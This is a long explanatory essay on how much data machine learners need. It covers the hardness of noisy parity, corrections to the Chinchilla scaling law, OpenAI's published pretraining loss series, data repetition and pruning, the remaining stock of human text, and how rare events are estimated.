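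*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applies the new 3-SAT methods to LWE in another attack, which runs on an ordinary computer. ChatGPT wrote the derivation under Smart's direction. The attack takes less than exponential time only if the range of possible errors grows more slowly than any power of n. In Vardi's version, the errors spread over a range of about √n, which is too wide.

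The hardness of noisy parity has less theoretical support than that of LWE. Theorists have shown that solving typical cases of LWE would also solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) explains that comparable results for noisy parity mostly cover noise rates close to 50 percent, where labels are nearly random. At lower rates, including the 10 percent of the running example, the main evidence for hardness is that nobody has found a fast algorithm. That kind of evidence proved fallible in October 2026, when several long-standing conjectures were refuted within a few weeks. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists them and argues that lower bounds without assumptions have become more important.

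### Does natural data behave like this?

Parity is hard for gradient descent partly because the input bits are perfectly random. Barak and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned parities efficiently from less uniform inputs. For example, suppose the label is the parity of 3 bits out of 100, and each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time. When a relevant bit is 0, the label is even 62.5 percent of the time, and when it is 1, 37.5 percent. For an irrelevant bit, the label is even about 56 percent of the time either way, so the learner can find the relevant bits one at a time. This wouldn't work for a parity of 50 bits, because the difference roughly halves with each further relevant bit.

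Real inputs are rarely uniformly distributed, and their parts are often informative on their own. A single word is a clue to a document's topic, as an edge is to the object in a photograph. The success of gradient descent on text and images is evidence that much of what people want to learn from them has a small leap, or at least has useful approximations that do.

Encrypted files are a clear case in which computation prevents learning. If the encryption is sound, no practical learner can predict their contents, however many files it has seen, even though a short program with the key could. There may be natural cases too. If a disease occurred only with a particular combination of ten genes, none of which had any effect without the others, averages over patients would reveal very little. It is hard to know how common such patterns are, because researchers mostly find patterns that their methods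 can detect.

The limits on gradient descent apply to training, not to everything a trained system can do. A language model that identifies parity as a possible rule can write a program for Gaussian elimination and solve the 100-bit problem from 110 clean examples, although training a network on the same examples would fail. As far as anyone knows, neither approach could solve noisy parity at 1,000 bits.

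Limited computation can prevent learning even when the data suffice, but the theorems don't show that this happens for the skills AI developers care about. Applying them to a particular skill would require showing that it contains a pattern like a long noisy parity, in which no part is informative on its own and no easier approximation is good enough.

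## How fast do language models' errors fall as training data grows?

Developers can't work out from the theorems how many tokens a language model needs, so they measure it. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, test how well each one predicts text that wasn't in its training data, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results.

Researchers measure a language model's errors by its loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this value over many tokens. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct next token a probability of 1.

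In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the fit supplies.

- **E** is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Text is partly unpredictable, so no reader could guess every next word.
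- **A/N^α** is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss from having limited data. B sets how large this term is, and β how quickly it shrinks.

Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens, or about 12 times as many with the published β of 0.28. This is slower than even the worst case in agnostic learning, where halving the excess error takes four times the data.

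### Correcting the constants

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and fitted the same formula to them. They estimated β at 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. At that value, halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much data, with a range of 6.0 to 7.4 times within one standard error.

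They found two causes for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. The faulty fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit and the team's other two methods imply about 20.

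Hoffmann and colleagues used about 20 when they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, so it saw roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula puts its loss at

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

About 92 percent of this loss would remain no matter how much data or how large a model was used. Halving the data term would take more than nine trillion tokens and lower the loss by about 0.04, or 2 percent. A reduction that small may still matter, because small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability.

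The two fits also differ on how much more data could reduce the loss. With the published constants, Chinchilla's data term is 0.163, more than twice the corrected figure. The unavoidable loss, E, is lower by about as much as the rest of the formula is higher. Researchers can't observe E directly and must infer it from how the curve bends, so a small error in the bend changes the estimate of how much remains to be learned.

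More recent work questions the form of the equation itself. Because it adds the two penalties separately, it implies that extra data help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on 404 training runs and found that it isn't so, since increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They propose

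L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which is the old formula when k is 1. On their own set of runs, the old formula's predictions for models larger than any in the fit, on more data, were off by 5.2 percent on average, and the new formula's by 0.7 percent. Only three runs went into that comparison. On seven such runs from the larger set, the two did about equally well, with errors of 2.5 and 2.3 percent.

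Videau and colleagues also measured the benefit of an additional token without assuming either formula. The benefit fell roughly as D^(−1.3), which corresponds to a β of about 0.3. Halving the data term would then take around 10 times as much data, though the rounding of β alone means the factor could be anywhere from 7 to 16.

### How far can a larger model replace data?

A developer who is short of data can compensate by training a larger model, but the formula implies a limit to how much this can help.

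Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between the two. The loss is lowest when moving a little compute from one to the other no longer reduces it.

1. At that compute-optimal point, α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The model term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term.
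2. With an unlimited model, the model term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of (1 + β/α) before the loss is back where it was.
3. The data term grows by that factor when the number of tokens falls by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

At every scale, a model of unlimited size would need less training data to reach the same loss, by a factor of 8.5 with the published constants or 7.1 with the corrected ones. With the corrected constants, it could have matched Chinchilla's loss using just under 200 billion tokens, but not 20 billion.

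Most of the saving comes early, and the price rises steeply. These figures use the corrected constants and start from a compute-optimal model.

| Parameters | Reduction in tokens for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.5-fold | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 times as many | 5.3-fold | 19 times as much |
| 1,000 times as many | 6.3-fold | 160 times as much |
| Unlimited | 7.1-fold | Unlimited |

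All of this assumes that the formula holds far outside the range in which anyone has tested it, and there is some reason to doubt that. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. These runs had the least data for their size, fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and a model of unlimited size would have even less. Videau and colleagues also found that the old formula is least accurate when size and data are out of proportion, with errors of up to several percent of the loss. At Chinchilla's loss, a 5 percent error would be 0.1, which is more than its entire data term. In Videau and colleagues' own formula, the exponent k cancels out of the calculation above, so the expression for the saving is unchanged, but α and β have to come from a new fit.

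The limit also applies only to models that start at the compute-optimal point, and leading models don't. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that developers train them on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data. They do so because a smaller model is cheaper to run, both for users and during later training. For a model trained to that extreme, the corrected formula implies that one with about four times as many parameters could reach the same loss on roughly a twentieth of the tokens. Developers therefore use part of this data to save money, and one who ran out of text could train a larger model on less of it.

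### Why might the exponent be so small?

In one theory, β depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways the data can vary. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but far fewer quantities, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light, account for most of the differences between photographs. Sharma and Kaplan connected scaling exponents to intrinsic dimension in 2020, and Bahri and colleagues developed the idea in 2021.

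Suppose D examples are spread evenly over a region with d dimensions, and the learner fills the space between them by interpolation. Along a line, twice as many examples halve the gaps. In ten dimensions, halving the gaps takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. In general the gaps shrink as D^(−1/d). If the pattern is smooth and the learner joins the examples with straight pieces, its error shrinks as the square of the gap. Close to the best possible prediction, the extra loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls as the fourth power of the gap. That gives

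β = 4/d

The dimension d would be about 11 with the corrected β and about 14 with the published one. The theory did reasonably well in experiments where one network learned to imitate another on artificial inputs, because the researchers could choose the dimension. For text, the figure of 11 comes only from solving the formula for d. Words are not points in a smooth space, so the dimension would have to describe some internal representation of them. Another theory derives similar curves from the large number of rare items in language.

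If the dimension does determine β, a better training method might lower B without changing β, which would reduce the data needed to reach any given loss by the same factor. A method that changed how the network represents text could save more data. In the artificial language that Korchinski and colleagues studied, a learner that predicted its own latents avoided the growth in data that token prediction required.

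### The loss that OpenAI published

A fitted curve describes one combination of network design and training method on one kind of data. Until recently, outsiders could not see how far the leading companies had moved from the 2022 curve. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use loss to set shared safety standards.

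overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models went below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent at 0.76. These numbers can't go into the Chinchilla formula, because OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, which is much more predictable than ordinary text.

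*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the series, which covers 13 models, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

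Under a fixed scaling law, if a company multiplies its data and parameters by the same factors every year, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by a roughly constant percentage, so the loss falls by less each year. If it falls by more each year instead, the company increased its resources more quickly, its recipe or data improved, or the measurement changed.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous gw, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while research and computing power accumulated, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied everything at once in a few large runs. gw calls this explanation, which requires no new kind of progress, the null hypothesis to beat. It fits Mowshowitz's (2026) reading, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell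 steeply. After a period with almost no improvement, an ordinary rate of improvement will look several times faster.

Anthropic's record partly supports this explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that part of the difference may be because OpenAI's loss had been so flat beforehand. A backlog at OpenAI wouldn't explain a faster fall at Anthropic, if there was one.

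The measurement may also be wrong. Mowshowitz mentions that the set of test code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact. He also mentions that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in the flat years, but it would not explain a fall that began two years later.

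Another criticism is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code whether or not they had improved at prediction in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the three sets of scores correlated strongly. This weakens the criticism, though OpenAI's data mix could have shifted more than those of the open models.

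Even if every number is right, the series doesn't show how data-efficient the models are, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same chart against training compute, and judging data efficiency would also require a chart against training tokens. A larger model, a longer training run, cleaner data and a better training recipe all lower the loss, but only some of these mean that a system learns more from each token.

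Not knowing the unavoidable loss adds to the difficulty. Suppose OpenAI had kept one training recipe, with the corrected β, and increased data and model size in proportion. Reducing the loss on its test code from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 2.2 times the data if the unavoidable loss were 0.3, and about 6 times if it were 0.6.

Loss also differs from ability. It measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that at a fixed loss, open models still gained about 6.9 points a year on a similar index, roughly half the pace of the best open models overall.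 The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. Techkoll reports that two capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, a skill that raises scores on such indices but that loss does not measure.

### Better data or better recipes?

Separating the causes requires varying them one at a time, which Patel and Han did with public materials from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a representative open recipe and a representative collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing losses would have been unfair when the training text differed.

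Newer data reduced the compute a model needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since the sum of their effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. Together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, or by nearly half every year.

Under the compute-optimal rule, a developer who needs 12 times less compute would use about 3.5 times fewer parameters and 3.5 times fewer tokens, so the saving in data is smaller than the saving in compute. But the result does show that a token count means little by itself. In 2019 the data were about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 the collections came from scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers had trained classifiers to pick out the text that most improved a model. A small model learns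 more per token from the later collections.

The experiments were small, and the largest used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, enough to train a compute-optimal model of about 300 million parameters on six billion tokens. Patel and Han expect better data to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text along with good. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model must train on it many times, which works less well than training on a larger collection of lower quality.

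Recipes may help more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold at 10²⁵. Patel and Han note that much research on recipes has gone into making huge training runs possible at all, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and that tests on small models can't detect this benefit.

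Byrnes (2026) reaches a similar split by a different method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency perhaps 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Much of the rest came from better data, handling longer inputs, and fitting the software to particular hardware. Gains from fitting software to hardware are limited because a chip can't be more than fully used.

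Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from hardware-specific optimisation and 8-fold from better data. The figure for data is not far from Patel and Han's 12, and the figure for algorithms is close to their 3.7. However, Byrnes chose the four factors to multiply to 600 and disclaims any expertise in training language models, which weakens this agreement as evidence.

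Others have estimated much faster algorithmic progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that it was about fourfold a year, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. The objection to Epoch's estimate is that the Transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with scale, so training larger Transformers looks like continuing algorithmic progress even if nobody changes the algorithm.

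Byrnes takes this history as tentative support for the view that researchers quickly get close to the best their data and hardware allow, unless the paradigm changes. Byrnes wrote that in February 2026, the month in which Cotra and Denain place the break in OpenAI's loss. The estimate of 30 percent a year could still be right if the fall since then came mostly from larger runs, as gw suspects, but it is already out of date if the fall came from new recipes. OpenAI could settle this by using its 2023 and 2026 recipes to train models of the same size on the same tokens, and publishing both losses.

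## When does an example tell a learner something new?

A scaling law measures data by the number of tokens, but some examples teach a learner much more than others. In the 20-word spam filter, the first legitimate message containing only "invoice" and "meeting" ruled out three-quarters of the possible lists, and an identical second message ruled out none.

Information theorists measure data novelty, the average reduction in uncertainty that an example brings, as the mutual information between the next example and the pattern, conditional on the earlier examples. It is a difference between two averages:

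novelty = the learner's surprise at the next example − the surprise of someone who already knows the pattern

Surprise is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the observer gave to what happened. If all the lists are equally likely at the start, the learner gives the first message a one-in-four chance of being legitimate before it sees the label. The label carries 2 bits of surprise if the message is legitimate and 0.42 bits if it is spam, for an average of 0.81 bits. Someone who knew the correct list would feel no surprise, so all 0.81 bits are novelty. The second message has no novelty, because the learner can already predict its label.

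*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) proves that an ideal learner's expected avoidable error (its excess loss) on the next example equals the information it gains from that example. If the expected avoidable error is zero, the learner therefore learns nothing from the example. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) build a general theory on this equality in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*.

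### Why each example adds less

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with equal probability. The first flip provides 0.28 bits about that chance. After n flips, the learner knows it to within roughly 1/√n, so it can distinguish about √n different values. Picking out one of √n values takes ½ log₂ n bits, and the exact information from n flips is about 0.6 bits lower. A hundred flips provide 2.7 bits, ten thousand provide 6.0 and a million provide 9.4. Each further 3.3 bits requires multiplying the total number of flips by a hundred.

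If a pattern has d independent adjustable numbers instead of one, the total is about d times as large. In natural units (1.44 bits each) it grows as

(d/2) ln n

so the n-th example adds about d/(2n). For the coin, the hundredth flip adds 0.007 bits and the ten-thousandth adds 0.00007.

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby derive this growth for a wide range of problems and call it a law of diminishing returns. They also describe richer problems, with no fixed number of quantities to learn, in which the total grows as a power of n. They see hints that language is one of these problems.

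The scaling laws are consistent with this suggestion. With d fixed, the excess loss would eventually fall as 1/n, so halving it would take twice the data. For text, the corrected Chinchilla fit implies that halving the data term takes about 6.7 times the data. If the excess loss falls as D^(−0.37), the total learned grows as D^0.63, so doubling the text adds 55 percent to that total, whereas doubling the number of coin flips adds only half a bit. The slow fall in loss makes training expensive, but it also means that a model can still learn something from the trillionth token.

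### Noise, and patterns that look like noise

A hundred flips of the unknown coin contain about 75 bits, of which only 2.7 concern the coin's bias. The rest is noise, which would surprise even someone who knew the bias exactly. If the learner already knows that the coin is fair, each flip carries one bit of surprise but no novelty. A developer who kept only the text that a model predicted worst would therefore collect a lot of random characters.

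Whether an example tells a learner something new also depends on the learner's computing power. A program can expand a secret 128-bit key into a billion bits that look random. An ideal learner that knew the program could test every key, and after seeing a few hundred bits it could usually predict the rest. It would learn 128 bits of information in total. A real learner can't test 2¹²⁸ keys, so the whole string looks random to it.

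Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They define it in three steps.

1. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit.
2. For each program, add its own length in bits to the average number of bits needed to record the data using its probabilities.
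3. Take the program with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure in the data. The bits needed to record the data measure what still looks random at that time limit.

For coin flips, the best program gives every string the same probability. This program is very short, so the epiplexity is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same is true of the billion bits made from a key, if the generator is secure against every fast algorithm.

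Researchers can't search all programs, so they train a neural network on the data and estimate epiplexity from its loss curve. One estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. This area is small if the loss never falls, as with noise, or falls at once, as with a trivial pattern. It is large if the model keeps improving for a long time.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours, and the model had to predict the row after 48 steps. Only 256 such rules exist, so an ideal learner needs at most 8 bits to identify the right one. The networks learned the periodic rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on the chaotic rule 30. On rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, they improved slowly throughout training, so its epiplexity was high. In another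 experiment on rule 54, epiplexity fell abruptly once a model had enough computation to simulate the rule step by step, because its predictions no longer required information about the shapes.

Even the order of the data matters to a limited learner. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games that gave either the moves or the final board first. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and the models that had to do this learned more structure. They later judged positions more accurately than the other models, though they were no better at chess puzzles.

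Text had more epiplexity than chess games or small photographs, and over 99 percent of the information in the photographs was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for how much structure a learner with unlimited compute would extract from data that follow a scaling law. For 1.4 trillion tokens of text and the corrected Chinchilla constants, the formula gives about 11 gigabytes, or 2 percent of the information in the text. This figure is rough because their more rigorous method typically gives estimates several times smaller. Epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and that structure may be irrelevant to the task a developer has in mind.

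### Reading the same text again

An ideal learner learns nothing new from an exact copy of an example it has already seen. But a neural network adjusts only slightly after each batch, so it misses much of the structure in the data on the first pass and can learn more on a second. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of compute, training on the same text for up to about four passes was nearly as good as training on fresh text. After that, further passes helped less and less.

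Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared them with models of the same size that saw only fresh text. If four passes over a billion tokens gave the same loss as one pass over three billion fresh tokens, the three billion repeated tokens would have helped as much as two billion fresh ones, so each would be worth 0.67 of a fresh token.

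A token on the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The later decline depended on the amount of training per parameter. With 5 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to zero or below by the eighth pass, but with 300 it was still about 0.65. The number of passes at which the average value reaches one half is roughly

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

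This is about 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal amount. It would be about 17 at 2,000 tokens per parameter, the extreme that Patel and Han describe for leading models, but the formula deserves little trust so far outside the range of the experiments.

Repeating text too many times can leave a model worse than a single pass would. This happened in about a quarter of the runs where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison. For the same amount of text, larger models reach the point of harm after fewer passes. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repeating each portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

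Chai and Xiong kept the training recipe fixed, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) made three changes to it in *Pre-training under infinite compute* to find out how much a developer with unlimited computing power could get from only 200 million tokens of web text. With the ordinary recipe, the loss eventually rose with more passes over the data, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

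- **Stronger weight decay.** This is a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, which discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily with model size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.
- **Ensembles.** They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each already beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.
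- **Different settings for ensemble members.** Models that overfit a little individually worked better together, perhaps because each had learned different features of the text. This lowered the estimated limit for an ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27.

Combining larger models with larger ensembles lowered the limit again. Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match this result, even with unlimited compute. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage, so the final model need not take much compute to run.

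The factor of 5.17 compares two extrapolated limits for training on 200 million tokens. Patel's estimate for leading models starts at ten trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many. The fitted curves predict that the gain persists with more text. In a test on mathematical text that needed no extrapolation, an ensemble that made repeated passes over 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion, a reported 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. In these experiments, at least, standard training left most of the text's value unused.

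### Near-copies and redundant examples

Much of the repetition on the web is inexact. A hundred sites may publish the same press release under different headlines, and a model can learn almost nothing new from any copy after the first. Developers therefore use deduplication to remove near-copies as well as exact ones. Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that this improves language models. One likely reason is that copies concentrate repetition on a few documents, since Chai and Xiong found that the same number of repeats does more damage when it falls on fewer examples.

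Data pruning also removes examples that add little to the rest, even if they are not copies. Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that pruning could make error fall faster than the usual scaling laws predict. Random new examples mostly repeat what a model has already learned, which is partly why error falls so slowly. In their theory, error could fall exponentially as the data grew if the model received only well-chosen examples. It was better to keep hard examples when data were plentiful and easy ones when data were scarce.

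However, keeping only the hardest examples can fail badly. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) reports that after removing 90 percent of the data, methods that keep the "most important" examples did worse than random selection because whole regions of the data were missing. The paper's own method, which keeps examples of every level of difficulty, did better than both.

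In *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials*, Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026) used this method to remove up to 99 percent of the training data for networks that predict how densely electrons gather at each point around a material's atoms. The data came from computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculations. With 90 percent of the points removed, the predictions were about as accurate as before. With 99 percent removed, the errors grew, but for three of the four materials the energies calculated from the predictions stayed within 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of chemical accuracy.

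The table gives the largest share of points that Hossain and colleagues could remove while meeting that standard.

| Material | Keeping the hardest points | Random removal | Keeping all levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Water | 40% | 99% | 99% |
| Silicon–germanium–tin alloy | 40% | 90% | 99% |
| Chromium–iron–cobalt–nickel alloy | 40% | 40% | 90% |

The pruned networks also worked in most unfamiliar cases, such as crystals with missing atoms. The exception was again the four-metal alloy with 99 percent removed. Hossain and colleagues attribute the redundancy to electrons responding mainly to nearby atoms, which means that points in very different places can have nearly identical surroundings. The networks received 236 or 295 numbers describing each point, but most estimates put the intrinsic dimension of the data at 65 to 90.

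An example in this study is one point in space, not a whole material or simulation. The four-metal alloy had 160 million points, so even 1 percent of them is 1.6 million. Hossain and colleagues also had to run all the simulations before choosing which points to keep. In *Zabrali modelom AI aż 99% danych. Nie uwierzysz, co stało się później*, a news report on the study, Łysoń (2026) points out that larger savings would require a way to plan fewer simulations. Hossain and colleagues suggest running a simulation only until it stops producing new local surroundings, but have not yet tried this.

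Text is probably much less redundant than materials data. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, removing a random 90 percent of Chinchilla's tokens would raise its loss by about 0.10, which is more than the formula's entire data term for the full dataset. Gains from filtered web text suggest that careful selection would reduce the damage, but they don't establish a result for language comparable to the one for materials.

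### How much human text is left?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public text written by people. In 2024, Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper forecast that, if trends continued, developers would train models on about that much text at some point between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained small models on extra data.

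As of December 2026, the forecast window is open. Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for leading models overlaps with the estimated stock of text. Models could reach these counts without training on the whole stock, because a token count can include repeated passes and text that other models generated, and quality filters discard much of the web.

According to figures cited by Kim and colleagues, web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold. Under the compute-optimal rule, four times as much compute calls for twice as many tokens. After five years at those rates, developers would need 32 times as much text but have only 16 percent more. Training on all the available text four times would cover about two years of the growth in demand, and a fivefold gain in data efficiency would cover slightly more than two. These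 gains overlap because the recipe Kim and colleagues used already includes repeated passes.

Some kinds of text are much scarcer. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as examples. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028. If the same share applied to Epoch's 300 trillion tokens, there would be about 4 trillion tokens of Chinese text, less than half of Patel's low estimate for one leading model.

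Developers can also look for data outside the public web. In July 2026 the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported that AI companies were buying used books in bulk, in orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies.

AI has reduced the supply of one useful kind of text. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, where other programmers answered them in public. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number fell below 50,000 because people were asking AI instead, according to the technology outlet ifanr. The old answers remain available for training, but they can't cover problems with newer software.

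## Why do rare facts and events take so much data to learn?

Once a learner has picked up the common patterns, the ones it still has to learn tend to be rare. If a rare event appears in a fraction p of examples, the chance that n independent examples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. A learner therefore needs about three million examples to be 95 percent sure of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once.

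A learner needs nearly 16 million examples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least ten times. It also usually has many rare things to learn at once. If there are a million different events and each has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in an example, a learner that sees three million examples will miss about 50,000 of the events. It needs almost 17 million examples to have a 95 percent chance of missing none.

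The same calculation also shows that if an event hasn't occurred in n examples, its probability is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000.

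### Estimating what is still unseen

A learner can estimate the chance that the next example will be something new from the number of things it has seen only once. Suppose six of a user's first 20 messages come from a bank, five from a sister, four from an employer, two from a gym, and one each from a plumber, a school and a charity. Three senders have written only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next message comes from a new sender is 3/20, or 15 percent.

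This works because the next message is in much the same position as any of the 20 already received. Three of those, from the plumber, the school and the charity, have senders who don't appear among the other 19, so a message picked at random is new relative to the rest in three cases out of 20. The next message should be new about as often.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) showed that when the number of messages, n, is large, the method's typical error is at worst about 0.79/√n. The formula gives 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 messages and 18 points for 20 messages, so the 15 percent above is only a rough guess.

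The method is less useful when very little is missing. With 10,000 messages, the estimate is always a multiple of 1/10,000, so it can't measure a missing share of one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) recounts a proof that no method can estimate the missing share with a small relative error for every distribution.

### A long tail slows even a perfect memory

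*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a learner that remembers every example perfectly and never generalises. It makes a mistake only when it sees an item for the first time, so its error rate is the probability that the next item is new. If the items have a long tail, where the i-th most common item has probability proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the error falls as follows:

1. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with a frequency well above 1/n and missed those well below it.
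2. The dividing line falls at about rank n^(1/(1+α)).
3. All the items beyond rank r together make up a share of roughly r^(−α).
4. The error is therefore roughly n^(−α/(1+α)).

The learner's error falls as a power law in the number of examples, as in the scaling laws fitted to language models. With α = 1, the learner still fails on just under 1 percent of items after 10,000 examples, and halving its error takes four times the data. With α = 0.1, the tail is much heavier, so the learner fails on about half of all items after 10,000 examples and a third after a million. Halving the error then takes 2,048 times the data.

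With a fixed number of equally common items, the error would fall exponentially. This learner remembers every item after seeing it once, so its error falls slowly only because there are always rarer items it hasn't seen.

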